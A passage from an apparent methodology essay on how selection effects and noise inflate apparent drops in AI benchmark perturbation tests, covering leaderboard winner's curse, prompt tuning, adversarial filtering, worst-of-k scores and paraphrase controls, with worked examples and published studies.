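By the last estimate, differences in selection frequency account for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The estimate assumes that annotators are interchangeable and that the chosen curves can describe the real distributions. The result changed little when Engstrom and colleagues varied the numbers of parameters and annotators. But some annotators accept more images than others whatever the images show, and modeling this would probably explain more of the gap. The jackknife probably also corrects too little, because its estimate rises slightly faster than the method assumes as annotators are added.

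The correction also weakens the argument against overfitting. Before the correction, each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with 1.13 points on the new ones. After it, the figure is 1.01 ± 0.09, which no longer shows that newer classifiers gained more on the new images than on the old. There is no clear sign of diminishing returns either.

The classifiers really do perform worse on ImageNet-v2, but the bias undermines the claim that its images are as easy as the old ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people classified both sets about equally well. If so, the classifiers have a real weakness with images that crowd workers accept less readily, even though people can still identify them.

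A later explanation is that many photographs show several objects, but ImageNet counts only one label as correct. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, found that the accuracy gap between the two sets shrinks substantially when the scoring allows for several valid labels. They cite an earlier sample in which 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones had more than one valid label. By itself, this difference could explain at most 4.4 points of the drop, and only if classifiers failed on every such image and on no others. The shares are also uncertain, since a full relabelling of ImageNet-v2 in Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024), *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, found several valid labels on 47.88% of its images. This explanation may overlap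 with the earlier one, since annotators may hesitate over cluttered photographs.

The same error can occur when researchers write new questions to replace ones that a model may have memorised. Suppose they draft 2,000 questions. The model always solves 400 of them, solves another 600 with probability 0.6 and never solves the remaining 1,000. It averages 38% on these drafts, against 68% on the example benchmark. To match the benchmark's difficulty, the researchers run the model once and keep 680 questions that it solved and 320 that it failed. The model therefore scores 68% on the new set in that run, but it scores 58.8% in a fresh run, because the drafts are harder than the benchmark and the model solved some of the 680 by luck.

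The resulting paper would report two sets "matched for difficulty" and a drop of 9.2 points, which would look like evidence of memorisation. To check the match, the researchers need to measure the difficulty of both sets again, using model runs or human raters that played no part in choosing the questions. Any model they use must be one that cannot have memorised the old set, since memorisation would make the old questions look easier.

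### Testing the top model of a leaderboard

Researchers who want to know whether high scores are fragile often start with the models at the top of a leaderboard. The top score is the highest of many noisy scores, so it tends to be too high, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

Suppose ten models all have the solve probabilities of the example benchmark. Each has an expected score of 68%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points between runs. The highest of ten independent scores lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so the top model will score about 69.3%. If researchers then perturb the questions harmlessly and compare that model's new score with its published one, they will find a drop of about 1.3 points. With 27 models, the drop would be about 1.7 points. The other models would fall less on average, or rise, so the top model would also look unusually fragile.

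In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues describe hidden selection on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that rates models by which of two anonymous answers users prefer. Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to the leaderboard under different names to see how much scores could differ by chance alone. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. A company that published only the better score would have gained about 8 points over the average of the two. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Some of that 38-point gap may reflect a real difference in quality, which would be a good reason to choose the higher-scoring version. Several members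 of the team have submitted their own models to the leaderboard, but the result with identical copies does not depend on their view of its policies.

Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so testing 27 of them gives fewer than 27 independent chances. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how large a lead must be to be statistically significant after such a search. Depending on how similar the versions are, 27 of them require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones. They also compared 394 pairs of models ranked next to each other on another board, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to be significant even assuming no hidden versions were tested.

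*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much luck inflates the top score, an effect called the winner's curse, on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly drawing random subsets of the tasks and ranking the models again. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 models tied for first at 79.2%, and the correction lowered this to 78.3%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points.

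These corrections apply to a retest on new tasks. A model may lead partly because the benchmark happens to contain tasks that suit it, and it would lose this advantage on a new set. A perturbation test reuses the same tasks, so the model should keep most of the advantage and lose only what came from lucky runs and wordings. The false drop should therefore be smaller than Xu and colleagues' figures.

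A warning sign in a paper is a "before" score copied from a leaderboard or the developer's announcement. Researchers can remove the bias by measuring a fresh baseline for the chosen model (at temperature 0, with neutral rewordings), using the same settings as for the perturbed questions. To test on new tasks, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of the tasks and took the winner's score from the other half. Across the benchmarks, the winner's scores on the two halves differed by 2.38 points on average, and their correction reduced this difference to 0.73.

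### Tuning the prompt on the original questions

Researchers usually try several prompts before they settle on one. If they choose it for its score on the original questions, the comparison favours the originals, even though the perturbed questions use the same prompt.

Suppose 20 prompts are equally good for the model in the example benchmark. Each prompt changes which of the uncertain questions the model solves, so the 20 scores vary around 68% with a standard deviation of 0.85 points, and the best score will average about 69.6%. If the researchers pick the best-scoring prompt and then reword the questions, its chance advantage on the old wording disappears and the score returns to 68%, a false drop of 1.6 points. If they had tuned and tested on only 100 questions of the same mix, the standard deviation would be 2.7 points and the false drop 5.0 points.

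At temperature 0, rerunning the original questions would not reveal this luck, and the drop on reworded questions would look like sensitivity to wording. In a sense it is, because this prompt does better on the original wording. But the search produced that advantage, and another prompt would have shown no drop on average.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, study this problem for ordinary benchmark scores. They include worked examples in the prompt and settings such as temperature, because developers can tune these on benchmark questions too. They fix a shortlist of candidates and set aside questions that the search never used. They then repeatedly split these questions in two, weight the candidates by their scores on one part, and measure performance on the other. In experiments with 11 open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, this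 procedure could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default one.

For a perturbation test, a single split of the questions may be enough. The researchers choose the prompt on one set and then compare the original and perturbed versions of the other. In the example, they could tune on 500 questions and test on the other 500, where choosing the winning prompt would not have inflated the score on either version. Alternatively, they could tune a prompt separately for each version with the same number of attempts. Both scores would then be too high by about the same amount, so the difference between them would be roughly right.

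Researchers often describe their choice of prompt only in a sentence such as "we used the best-performing prompt in all conditions". Readers also need to know which questions the prompt performed best on and how many other prompts the researchers tried.

### Keeping questions because a model failed them

As models improve, benchmark builders look for harder questions, often by keeping those that a strong existing model gets wrong. This makes the benchmark harder for most models, but especially for the model used to filter the questions.

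In the example benchmark, the model (model A) fails 320 of the 1,000 questions on its first run. If a benchmark builder keeps only those 320, A's recorded score on the new benchmark is 0%. A model B with the same solve probability on every question would score 22.5%, as would A on a second run, so the gap between A's recorded score and B's is entirely due to luck in the filtering run.

If B also scored 68% on the full benchmark but had unrelated strengths and weaknesses, it would score about 68% on the filtered questions, while A would still score 22.5% on a rerun. The rerun removes A's bad luck, but the filtered questions still over-represent A's weaknesses and not B's. The filtered benchmark therefore makes B look three times as good as A, although the two are equal on the full set.

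Taori and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in ImageNet-A, a set of images selected because one classifier, ResNet-50, misclassified them. Classifiers with lower standard ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, but above that level, scores rose steeply as standard accuracy increased.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this effect by using each of 18 language models in turn to filter four datasets. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions and removed the questions that the classifiers usually answered correctly. They then ranked all 18 models on the remaining questions. Except for the weakest models, which had little room to fall, the model used for filtering usually dropped several places and never rose.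 They trained separate versions of the models for filtering and ranking, so the drop probably came more from a model's lasting weaknesses than from one unlucky training run.

They found a similar sign in ANLI, a dataset of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. People wrote its examples to get wrong answers from a particular model. On the two rounds written against RoBERTa-large, most models scored at about chance, while RoBERTa-large scored clearly below it. A model should be guessing on questions that are too hard for it, so a score below chance suggests that the writers had found examples that steer RoBERTa-large towards a wrong answer.

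Filtering can also select faulty questions. When stronger models were used as filters, human annotators agreed less often on the remaining examples. Some of these examples may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabeled, and a model that answers them sensibly can be marked wrong.

In a perturbation test, a filtered benchmark can hide a real drop in performance. If a perturbation lowers A's chance of solving each uncertain question from 60% to 50%, A will solve about 60 of the 320 filtered questions afterwards, or 18.8%. This looks like a large improvement over its recorded score of 0%, but it is 3.7 points below the 22.5% that A would score on a fresh run of the original versions.

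When a model does unusually badly on a "hard" or "adversarial" benchmark, readers should check whether that model, or a close relative, was used to choose the questions. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a benchmark's difficulty with the model used to build it. A fresh baseline is again enough for comparing a single model before and after a perturbation. Comparing different models requires unfiltered questions, or questions filtered using a model that is neither in the comparison nor closely related to one that is.

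## Choosing the perturbations: what happens when the worst of many is reported

Researchers choose perturbations as well as questions, models and prompts, and noisy scores can influence this choice too. A language model can easily reword a benchmark in dozens of ways, so a team may try many perturbations and publish only those that lowered the score, or quote the largest drop. A third practice is to keep every perturbation but count a question as solved only if the model gets every version right. All three practices can produce a drop from harmless changes, but the size of the drop differs, and only the third practice is well justified.

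### Publishing only the drops, or the largest one

Suppose researchers try ten harmless perturbations on the example benchmark. They run the model once on the original questions and once on each altered set. Every score has an expected value of 68% and a standard deviation of 0.85 points, so the difference between the original score and any altered score has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. On average, chance alone will make five of the ten altered scores lower than the original and five higher.

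| What the researchers report | Average false drop |
|---|---|
| The mean of all ten perturbations | 0 |
| Only the perturbations that lowered the score | 1.0 points |
| Only the largest drop | 1.3 points |
| Only drops that are significant at the 5% level | 2.8 points |

The significance test in the last row limits how often false drops pass, but a drop must exceed about 2.4 points to do so, so the false drops that pass are large. At 2.8 points, they are close to the real loss of 3 points in the earlier example of a harmful perturbation.

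A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm for one harmless perturbation in 20. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, among ten independent tests and 64% among 20. These figures include false gains as well as false drops. A team that publishes only drops would discard the gains, and its chance of at least one false drop among ten tests is 22%.

In practice the tests usually share one run of the original questions, so they are not independent. This lowers the chance of at least one false alarm among ten tests from 40% to about 29%. But the false alarms tend to occur together, because a lucky run on the original questions makes every perturbation look harmful. Several significant drops measured against the same original run are therefore weaker evidence than they appear.

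The largest drop is exaggerated even when the perturbations have real effects. Suppose the true scores under ten perturbations vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. On average, the worst perturbation will score 2.0 points below the mean of the ten. Perturbations regress to the mean just as questions do. True differences account for 1/(1 + 0.85²), or 58%, of the variance, so on a fresh test the same perturbation will score, on average, only 1.2 points below the mean.

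### Scoring each question by its worst version

The worst-of-k score needs separate arithmetic, because it picks the worst result for each question and not for the benchmark as a whole. Suppose the model answers the original question and k harmless rewordings of it, and each wording is a fresh draw with the same solve probability p. The model is right on the original and wrong on at least one rewording with probability p(1 − pᵏ). The share of originally solved questions that fail at least one version is therefore

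1 − E[pᵏ⁺¹]/E[p]

At k = 1, this is the false drop of the solved-only design. It grows with each added version, even though the average score on each version stays at 68%.

| Rewordings (k) | Right on every version | Right on at least one | Solved questions that fail at least one | Breaks | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 75.2% | 10.6% | 72 | 72 |
| 5 | 51.4% | 79.9% | 24.4% | 166 | 119 |
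| 20 | 50.0% | 80.0% | 26.5% | 180 | 120 |

A break means that the model solved the original question and failed at least one rewording, and a repair means that it failed the original and solved at least one rewording. A study with 20 variants gives each question 20 chances to flip, a problem that *Fragile Reasoning* and similar studies do not have because they use one variant per question. Flip rates are therefore not comparable between studies that use different numbers of variants. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) similarly describes its measured inconsistency as a lower bound because its set of paraphrases is finite.

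Counting repairs as well as breaks does not solve the problem. With one rewording they balance on average, but with 20 the example model shows 180 breaks and only 120 repairs. The expected difference, as a share of all questions, follows from subtracting the two probabilities for each question:

breaks − repairs = E[p − pᵏ⁺¹] − E[(1 − p) − (1 − p)ᵏ⁺¹]
= 2μ − 1 − E[pᵏ⁺¹] + E[(1 − p)ᵏ⁺¹]

At k = 1 the last two terms equal 1 − 2μ, which cancels the rest and leaves zero. As k grows, pᵏ⁺¹ shrinks towards zero for every question that the model does not always solve, and nearly every uncertain question flips at least once. Whether its flip counts as a break or a repair then depends only on the first answer. If the model usually solves the question, the first answer was probably right and the flip is a break. If the model usually fails it, the flip is probably a repair. For large k the difference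 approaches

(share of uncertain questions) × (2 × their average solve probability − 1)

In the example this is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 points.

Strong models tend to solve their uncertain questions more often than not, while weak models tend to fail theirs. The difference between breaks and repairs therefore tends to rise with accuracy. Three invented models, each with 600 uncertain questions out of 1,000, show how strong this pattern can be when 20 rewordings do no harm on average.

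| Always solved | Uncertain | Never solved | Score | Breaks | Repairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 600 at p = 0.25 | 350 | 20% | 150 | 449 | −29.9 points |
| 200 | 600 at p = 0.5 | 200 | 50% | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 350 | 600 at p = 0.75 | 50 | 80% | 449 | 150 | +29.9 points |

Each extra point of accuracy adds about one point to the difference. A researcher could conclude that rewording helps weak models and harms strong ones, although it does neither.

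The pattern is only a tendency. The stronger model from the discussion of solved-only designs has just 100 uncertain questions, so it would show a difference of 2 points, compared with 6 points for the weaker example model.

### Gains and losses in *The Wording Effect*

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report almost this pattern in real models. They tested eight open-weight models at temperature 0 on 500 questions from each of GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of harder mathematics problems. One language model rewrote each question in up to 32 ways, for example with a politer tone, a "farmer" or "detective" persona, extra whitespace or a code-like layout. A second model discarded rewrites that changed the correct answer, and a third judged the responses.

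The gap between worst-case and best-case accuracy averaged 74.7 points across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K questions. It answered the original and every rewrite correctly for only 38.2% of the questions, and at least one version correctly for 99.2%. Breaks (right answers that became wrong) minus repairs (wrong answers that became right) rose with the original score, with a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.08. Thakur and colleagues conclude that weak models gain more from rephrasing than they lose, that strong models lose far more than they gain, and that the best models' scores depend most on the wording.

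Harmless rewording could produce both the wide range and the correlation with accuracy. The invented models above have a slope of about 1.0. Part of the reason lies in the definitions, since breaks equal the original score minus the worst-case score, and repairs equal the best-case score minus the original. Subtracting gives

breaks − repairs = 2 × original score − worst − best

The original score appears on both sides of the correlation, which is the same mathematical coupling that affects solved-only tests. A slope of 1.08 means that the sum of the worst-case and best-case scores rises by 0.92 points for each additional point of original score.

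The repairs are also weaker evidence of hidden ability than they seem. Thakur and colleagues describe a repair as a capability that the original wording concealed. But on MMLU, a model that guessed at random among the four options on each of 21 attempts would get 99.8% of questions right at least once. The eight models' best-case scores were lower, ranging from 89.6% to 97.0%.

How far chance can explain Phi-4's worst-case score depends on the number of versions of each question, and the paper gives two figures for this. It first describes an average of 20.2 rewrites per question, ranging from 3 to 92. A later analysis refers to roughly 13 and reports that 67.2% of questions flip at least once, compared with 74.7% in the main results. The lower percentage would be consistent with fewer versions.

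For a given average, the chance of getting every version right is lowest when all questions are equally hard. If Phi-4 had a 93.4% chance of answering each version of every question correctly, it would get the original and all 20 rewrites right for 23.8% of questions, well below the 38.2% observed. But GSM8K questions had fewer rewrites than MMLU questions, so 20 is probably too high for them. With 13 rewrites, the figure would be 38.4%, and harmless rewrites could explain the result only if the questions hardly differed in difficulty, which is unlikely. The worst-case score is therefore weak evidence of some real harm, and the rates for individual edits are better evidence.

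Those rates compare the original with one rewrite at a time, so the number of rewrites does not inflate them. Extra whitespace made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, while interrogative expansion, which turns a problem into a series of smaller questions, made 48.9% wrong. A harmless edit should fix about as many answers as it breaks, but the highest fix rate for any edit was 21.6% of wrong answers. The models averaged 59% on the originals, so out of 100 questions interrogative expansion would break about 29 correct answers and fix at most 9 wrong ones. The two numbers would be equal only if the models had solved less than 31% of the originals. Unless the edit was applied mainly to questions that the models found unusually hard, it lowered their scores.

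The whitespace figure alone does not show harm. At 59% accuracy, losing 11.7% of the correct answers means losing about 7 in every 100 questions, and the change would offset that loss if it also corrected 17% of the wrong answers.

The models also largely agreed on which edits break the most answers, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Chance that was independent in each model would not produce this agreement. But a heavier edit makes a model's new answer depend less on its old one, so it can break more correct answers in every model without lowering average accuracy. Rewrites that kept a question's length about the same broke 19.6% of correct answers, those that shortened it broke 28.9%, and those that more than doubled it broke 34.7%. Without the number of wrong answers that each kind of rewrite corrected, these differences could reflect the size of the edit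 as well as real harm.

A more serious concern is that some rewrites may not have preserved the original problem. In one printed example, the task is to find the total thickness of four books. The excerpt of its interrogative expansion includes none of the books' measurements, and Phi-4 replies that it has insufficient information. The example is abridged, so the measurements may be in the omitted part. If they are not, the rewrite was faulty and Phi-4's reply was correct.

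Thakur and colleagues checked their pipeline by using other models to write, screen and judge the rewrites. The ranking of models by fragility hardly changed, but the average share of breaks fell from 45.9% to between 34.0% and 36.2%. Repairs fell less, from 28.8% to between 25.9% and 27.2%, so the average excess of breaks over repairs shrank from 17 points to between 7 and 10. They describe these shifts as within the confidence intervals for single results, but those intervals extend at most 4.4 points either way, and the share of breaks fell by at least 9.7 points. They have not compared the models' judgements with people's, and they say the most important open question about their exact figures is whether the judge is more lenient on one side.

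### The "reasoning gap" of functional benchmarks

An earlier measure combined a worst-of-k score with selection of solved questions. In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) rewrote problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, as short computer programs. Each program can put new numbers or words into its problem and compute the new answer. One set of problems generated this way is called a snapshot.

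The reasoning gap is the percentage decrease from static accuracy, the score on the original problems, to functional accuracy. Functional accuracy counts a problem as solved only if the model is right on the original and on all k snapshots, so the gap doesn't compare average scores on old and new problems. With three snapshots, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 25.98% to 10.82%, a drop of 15.2 points and a reasoning gap of 58.35%. That was the smallest gap among the models tested, and the largest was 80.31%.

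A gap defined this way can never be negative, and it is zero only if the model never fails a snapshot of a problem it solved in its original form. Srivastava and colleagues interpret a gap of 0 as true reasoning and a gap of 100 as full memorisation. Yet the model in the example benchmark has memorised nothing, and with three harmless snapshots its gap would be 20.8%. In one of their own examples, GPT-4 found the probability that the two E's are not adjacent when someone shuffles the letters of "SIXTEEN", then solved only one of three versions with other words. The definition counts this problem towards the gap, although a model that had only memorised the answer would probably have failed all three versions.

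However, the gap with one snapshot was already close to its value with three, and a second snapshot widened it slightly. If GPT-4 had been failing snapshots at random on problems it could often solve, each additional snapshot would have widened the gap noticeably. The small increase suggests that GPT-4 consistently failed most of the problems that made up the gap once their details changed. Memorisation would explain this, but so would lucky answers to the original versions of many problems it could rarely solve. Some snapshots may also have been harder than the originals, since the programs occasionally produced numbers of ten or more digits.

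Counting repairs would help to separate these explanations. Srivastava and colleagues converted only problems that at least one of their models had solved in its original form, because the others could not count towards functional accuracy. The 2,060 converted problems still include several hundred that GPT-4 had failed. If GPT-4 solved many of these in a snapshot, luck would explain a large part of the gap, but functional accuracy does not count such repairs.

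The published gap is also too small because it includes problems that never changed. Of the 541 problems that GPT-4 solved in every snapshot, 239 had no usable variation, so their "new" versions were identical to the originals. Excluding these leaves 1,060 problems that GPT-4 originally solved. It solved 302 of them in every snapshot, so the gap on problems that changed was about 72%.

A model is unlikely to solve an original problem and three new versions by luck, so functional accuracy is good evidence that the model can do the problems counted as solved. It is much weaker evidence that the model had memorised the rest.

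### When every answer has to be right

Some uses of AI need this kind of strict score. A company that lets a model run a process unattended cares more about the model's failures than its average performance, and an attacker can try many wordings until one works. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. A model with a 97% chance of getting each step right has less than an even chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake.

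*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built at Google, with 544 simple text and image questions grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. A model passes a family only if it answers all four versions correctly on each of four attempts, 16 answers in all (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed an average of 85.8% of families.

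The second figure is lower because the rule is stricter, and does not show that changing the questions harmed the models' performance. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The models did much better than this because their errors are concentrated in a minority of families. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, answered 97.8% of questions correctly and passed 92.4% of families, compared with the 70% expected if its errors had been independent. Comparing single-try and family scores therefore shows something about how errors cluster, if readers know what independent errors would have produced.

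Kelly and colleagues also report a "reliability gap", the share of families that a model solves at least once minus the share it solves every time, which ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Like the range in *The Wording Effect*, it subtracts a worst case from a best case, so it would widen if the exam required more attempts. Readers can use it to rank models that took the same exam, but not to compare them with models tested on a benchmark with different numbers of versions and attempts.

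Faisal reports that human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt at the original questions. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. Human errors may cluster as the models' do, but a fair comparison would have to require 16 correct answers from people too.

The exam's questions were also selected. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models failed it at least once in four attempts and a failure would look absurd to a person. This makes the exam useful for finding weaknesses, but its scores probably understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that the confidence intervals come from resampling whole families. This is appropriate because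 the four versions of a question are not independent evidence.

### Reporting many perturbations fairly

A team can prevent most of the selection by fixing its list of perturbations before it sees any scores and reporting every result. It should report the mean change in score across the list first, because harmless perturbations leave this mean at zero on average. In the example with ten perturbations, most of the remaining noise in the mean comes from the single run on the original questions, which all ten comparisons share. Averaging several runs on the original questions (or, at temperature 0, on neutral rewordings of them) would reduce this noise, but running more perturbations would hardly reduce it.

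To identify the most harmful perturbation, the team can choose it on one half of the questions and measure its effect on the other half. With ten harmless perturbations and 500 questions in each half, the largest drop in the first half will average 1.8 points, but the same perturbation will show no drop on average in the second half. At temperature 0, a rerun on the same questions cannot replace this step.

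Statistical corrections can control false alarms when a paper tests many perturbations. The Holm–Bonferroni method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests share a baseline. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. Neither method helps if the authors count only the tests they chose to publish.

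*JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, uses both methods. It bases its main claims on four comparisons, one for each task, which pool the graders and use the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the results for 98 separate combinations of grader and task and treats them as exploratory, so a striking result for a single grader can suggest a follow-up test but can't support a main claim.

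An effect's size also needs to be compared with chance, because an effect that looks large may be no larger than random grouping would produce. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined whether six features of a grading prompt, including its length and its choice of verb, affect how well models agree when they grade with it. Differences in these features seemed to explain 26% to 48% of the variation in agreement, but none of the features stood out from chance. When the study shuffled the feature labels 10,000 times, the random groupings explained just as much, because each group contained only about five paraphrases.

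A worst-of-k score should be compared with another worst-of-k score from the same number of neutral versions. Suppose a model answers the original and all five perturbed versions correctly for 40% of questions. The team should compare that 40% with the share of questions the model gets right on the original and all five repeats or neutral rewordings, not with its ordinary single-run score. In the example benchmark, five neutral versions are enough to lower the score to 51.4%.

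| Effect of the perturbation | Mean score on altered questions | Right on the original and all five versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 51.4% |
| Uncertain questions fall from 60% to 50% | 65.0% | 50.6% |
| Certain questions fall from 100% to 95% | 65.5% | 40.1% |

The mean and the worst-of-k score respond to different kinds of damage. When a perturbation lowers accuracy on questions the model already fails often, the worst-of-k score barely changes, because the model was unlikely to answer all five versions correctly anyway. When it causes occasional failures on questions the model otherwise always solves, the mean falls by only 2.5 points but the worst-of-k score falls by 11.3. A team that wants to detect rare failures therefore has good reason to report worst-of-k scores, as long as it also runs the control and reports the mean.

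Repeating a test with the same input measures only the noise between runs. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and score its progress on a task. Over ten runs with the same instruction, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09. Across paraphrases of the instruction it was 0.52, so run-to-run noise could not explain most of the variation. This shows that wording affects the scores, but not that any particular wording is worse than another.

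A neutral paraphrase is a stricter control than a rerun of the same question. Of 14 comparisons that Yang and colleagues found significant against reruns of medical questions, 12 were no longer significant against neutral paraphrases. They caution that the two tests also used different statistics, so the choice of control may not explain the whole change.

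## Running the controls: repeat the original and add a neutral change

Controls show how much a model's answers change when nothing relevant has changed. A perturbation test with full controls has four runs on the same questions:

1. Run the original questions.
2. Run them again with the same text and settings.
3. Run a neutral change of the questions, such as a plain paraphrase, that alters about as much text as the perturbation does.
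4. Run the perturbation.

The first run serves as the reference. If it was also used to select questions, the baseline score has to come from the second run, which repeats the original. Answers that change between these two runs show run-to-run noise. A neutral change adds the model's general sensitivity to wording, and the perturbation adds its own effect on top of both. Comparing the perturbation with the rerun therefore removes only run-to-run noise, while comparing it with the neutral change also removes the effect of rewording.

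The difference matters most at temperature 0. Suppose all the randomness in the example benchmark comes from wording, and each rewording is a fresh draw.

| Compared with the first run | Breaks | Repairs | Answers changed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the same text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral change | 72 | 72 | 144 | 0 |
| Perturbation: 60% questions fall to 50% | 90 | 60 | 150 | −3.0 points |
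| Perturbation: 60% questions rise to 70% | 54 | 84 | 138 | +3.0 points |

The harmful perturbation seems to have changed 150 answers when compared with the rerun, but it changed only six more than the neutral rewording did. The flip rate is also a poor measure of harm, because the helpful perturbation changes fewer answers than the neutral one. Researchers should therefore compare scores, or breaks minus repairs, as well as flip rates.

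### Reruns at temperature 0

In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of noise on 150 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model calls the right software function with the right arguments. They ran three models ten times each at temperature 0, and only 1, 3 and 4 of the 150 tasks, respectively, ever switched between right and wrong. They also made four light edits to every request and ran each edited version five times. The edits removed extra whitespace, put neutral labels around the request, or added a generic instruction before or after it. Each model's accuracy stayed within about 2 points across the four edits.

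Chen and colleagues report that the standard deviation of the differences between wordings was 11 to 58 times that between reruns. But they measured the wording differences on single tasks and the rerun differences on the score across all 150 tasks. Averaging over 150 tasks shrinks a standard deviation about twelvefold, which accounts for most of the reported ratio. Their appendix also gives rerun figures for single tasks, which can be compared directly with the wording figures.

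| Model | Between reruns, per task | Between wordings, per task | Ratio | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7 points | 16 points | 4.5 | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 points | 10 points | 1.0 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11 points | 19 points | 1.7 | 16 |

The square of each standard deviation is roughly the share of answers that changed. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.1% of answers changed between reruns and 2.7% between wordings, so a rerun would be a very misleading control. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share was about 1% in both cases. A team cannot tell which pattern its model follows without running the neutral change. A full paraphrase would probably change more answers than these edits, which left the request almost untouched.

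### Matching the size of the neutral change

Yang and colleagues make the case for a paraphrase control with medical exam questions. The model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% when they paraphrased the question, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence of gender bias.

Yang and colleagues used both controls in another experiment, on 100 patient cases. Two Llama models made three yes-or-no decisions about each case, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The researchers edited each case in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the language more hesitant and making it more colourful. This gave 24 combinations of edit, decision and model. For the rerun control, they drew ten answers to each original and ten to each edited version at temperature 0.7, then measured how far apart the two sets were. They pooled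 the 20 answers, shuffled them into two groups of ten and measured again, repeating this 10,000 times. If an edit has no effect, the original and edited answers should differ no more than the shuffled groups do.

In these tests, mentioned earlier, 14 effects exceeded the noise between reruns, but only two also exceeded the effect of a paraphrase. Both involved colourful language and the smaller model.

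A comparison with reruns can also make a steadier model look more sensitive. The gender swap had a significant effect on two of the three decisions for the larger model and on none for the smaller one. On one of those two decisions, both models' answers moved by almost the same amount, but the effect was significant only for the larger model because its repeated answers varied less than half as much as the smaller model's.

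The size of the paraphrase matters because larger edits change more answers. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens that a paraphrase altered from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one decision rose from 6% to 14%. They therefore measured how many tokens each edit changed and asked a language model for a paraphrase that changed about as many. For a gender swap that altered one token, the matching paraphrase turned "somewhat intense ache" into "fairly intense ache". The model matched the size of 196 of 200 gender edits, but only 43 of the 196 edits that changed more than a fifth of the text, where every failed paraphrase changed too little. Most of the colourful edits were this large, so their two significant results may be slightly inflated, although half of their paraphrases came very close to the target size.

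They also checked that the method could detect an obvious effect. After swapping the patient's gender, they asked the smaller model whether the patient was male. The model changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase.

Researchers can also adjust for the size of the edits after running the test. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) uses a language model to rate the strength of each edit, then compares flip rates only among edits of equal strength. This helps when no paraphrase can change as many tokens as a heavy edit does.

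If different edits of similar size have similar effects, a paraphrase is a reasonable stand-in for the noise in most perturbations. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) supports this, finding that types of perturbation were largely interchangeable and acted as noise. That finding is about averages, so a particular edit can still do real harm. Turning problems into a series of smaller questions seems to have done so in *The Wording Effect*.

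### How much instability survives the noise floor

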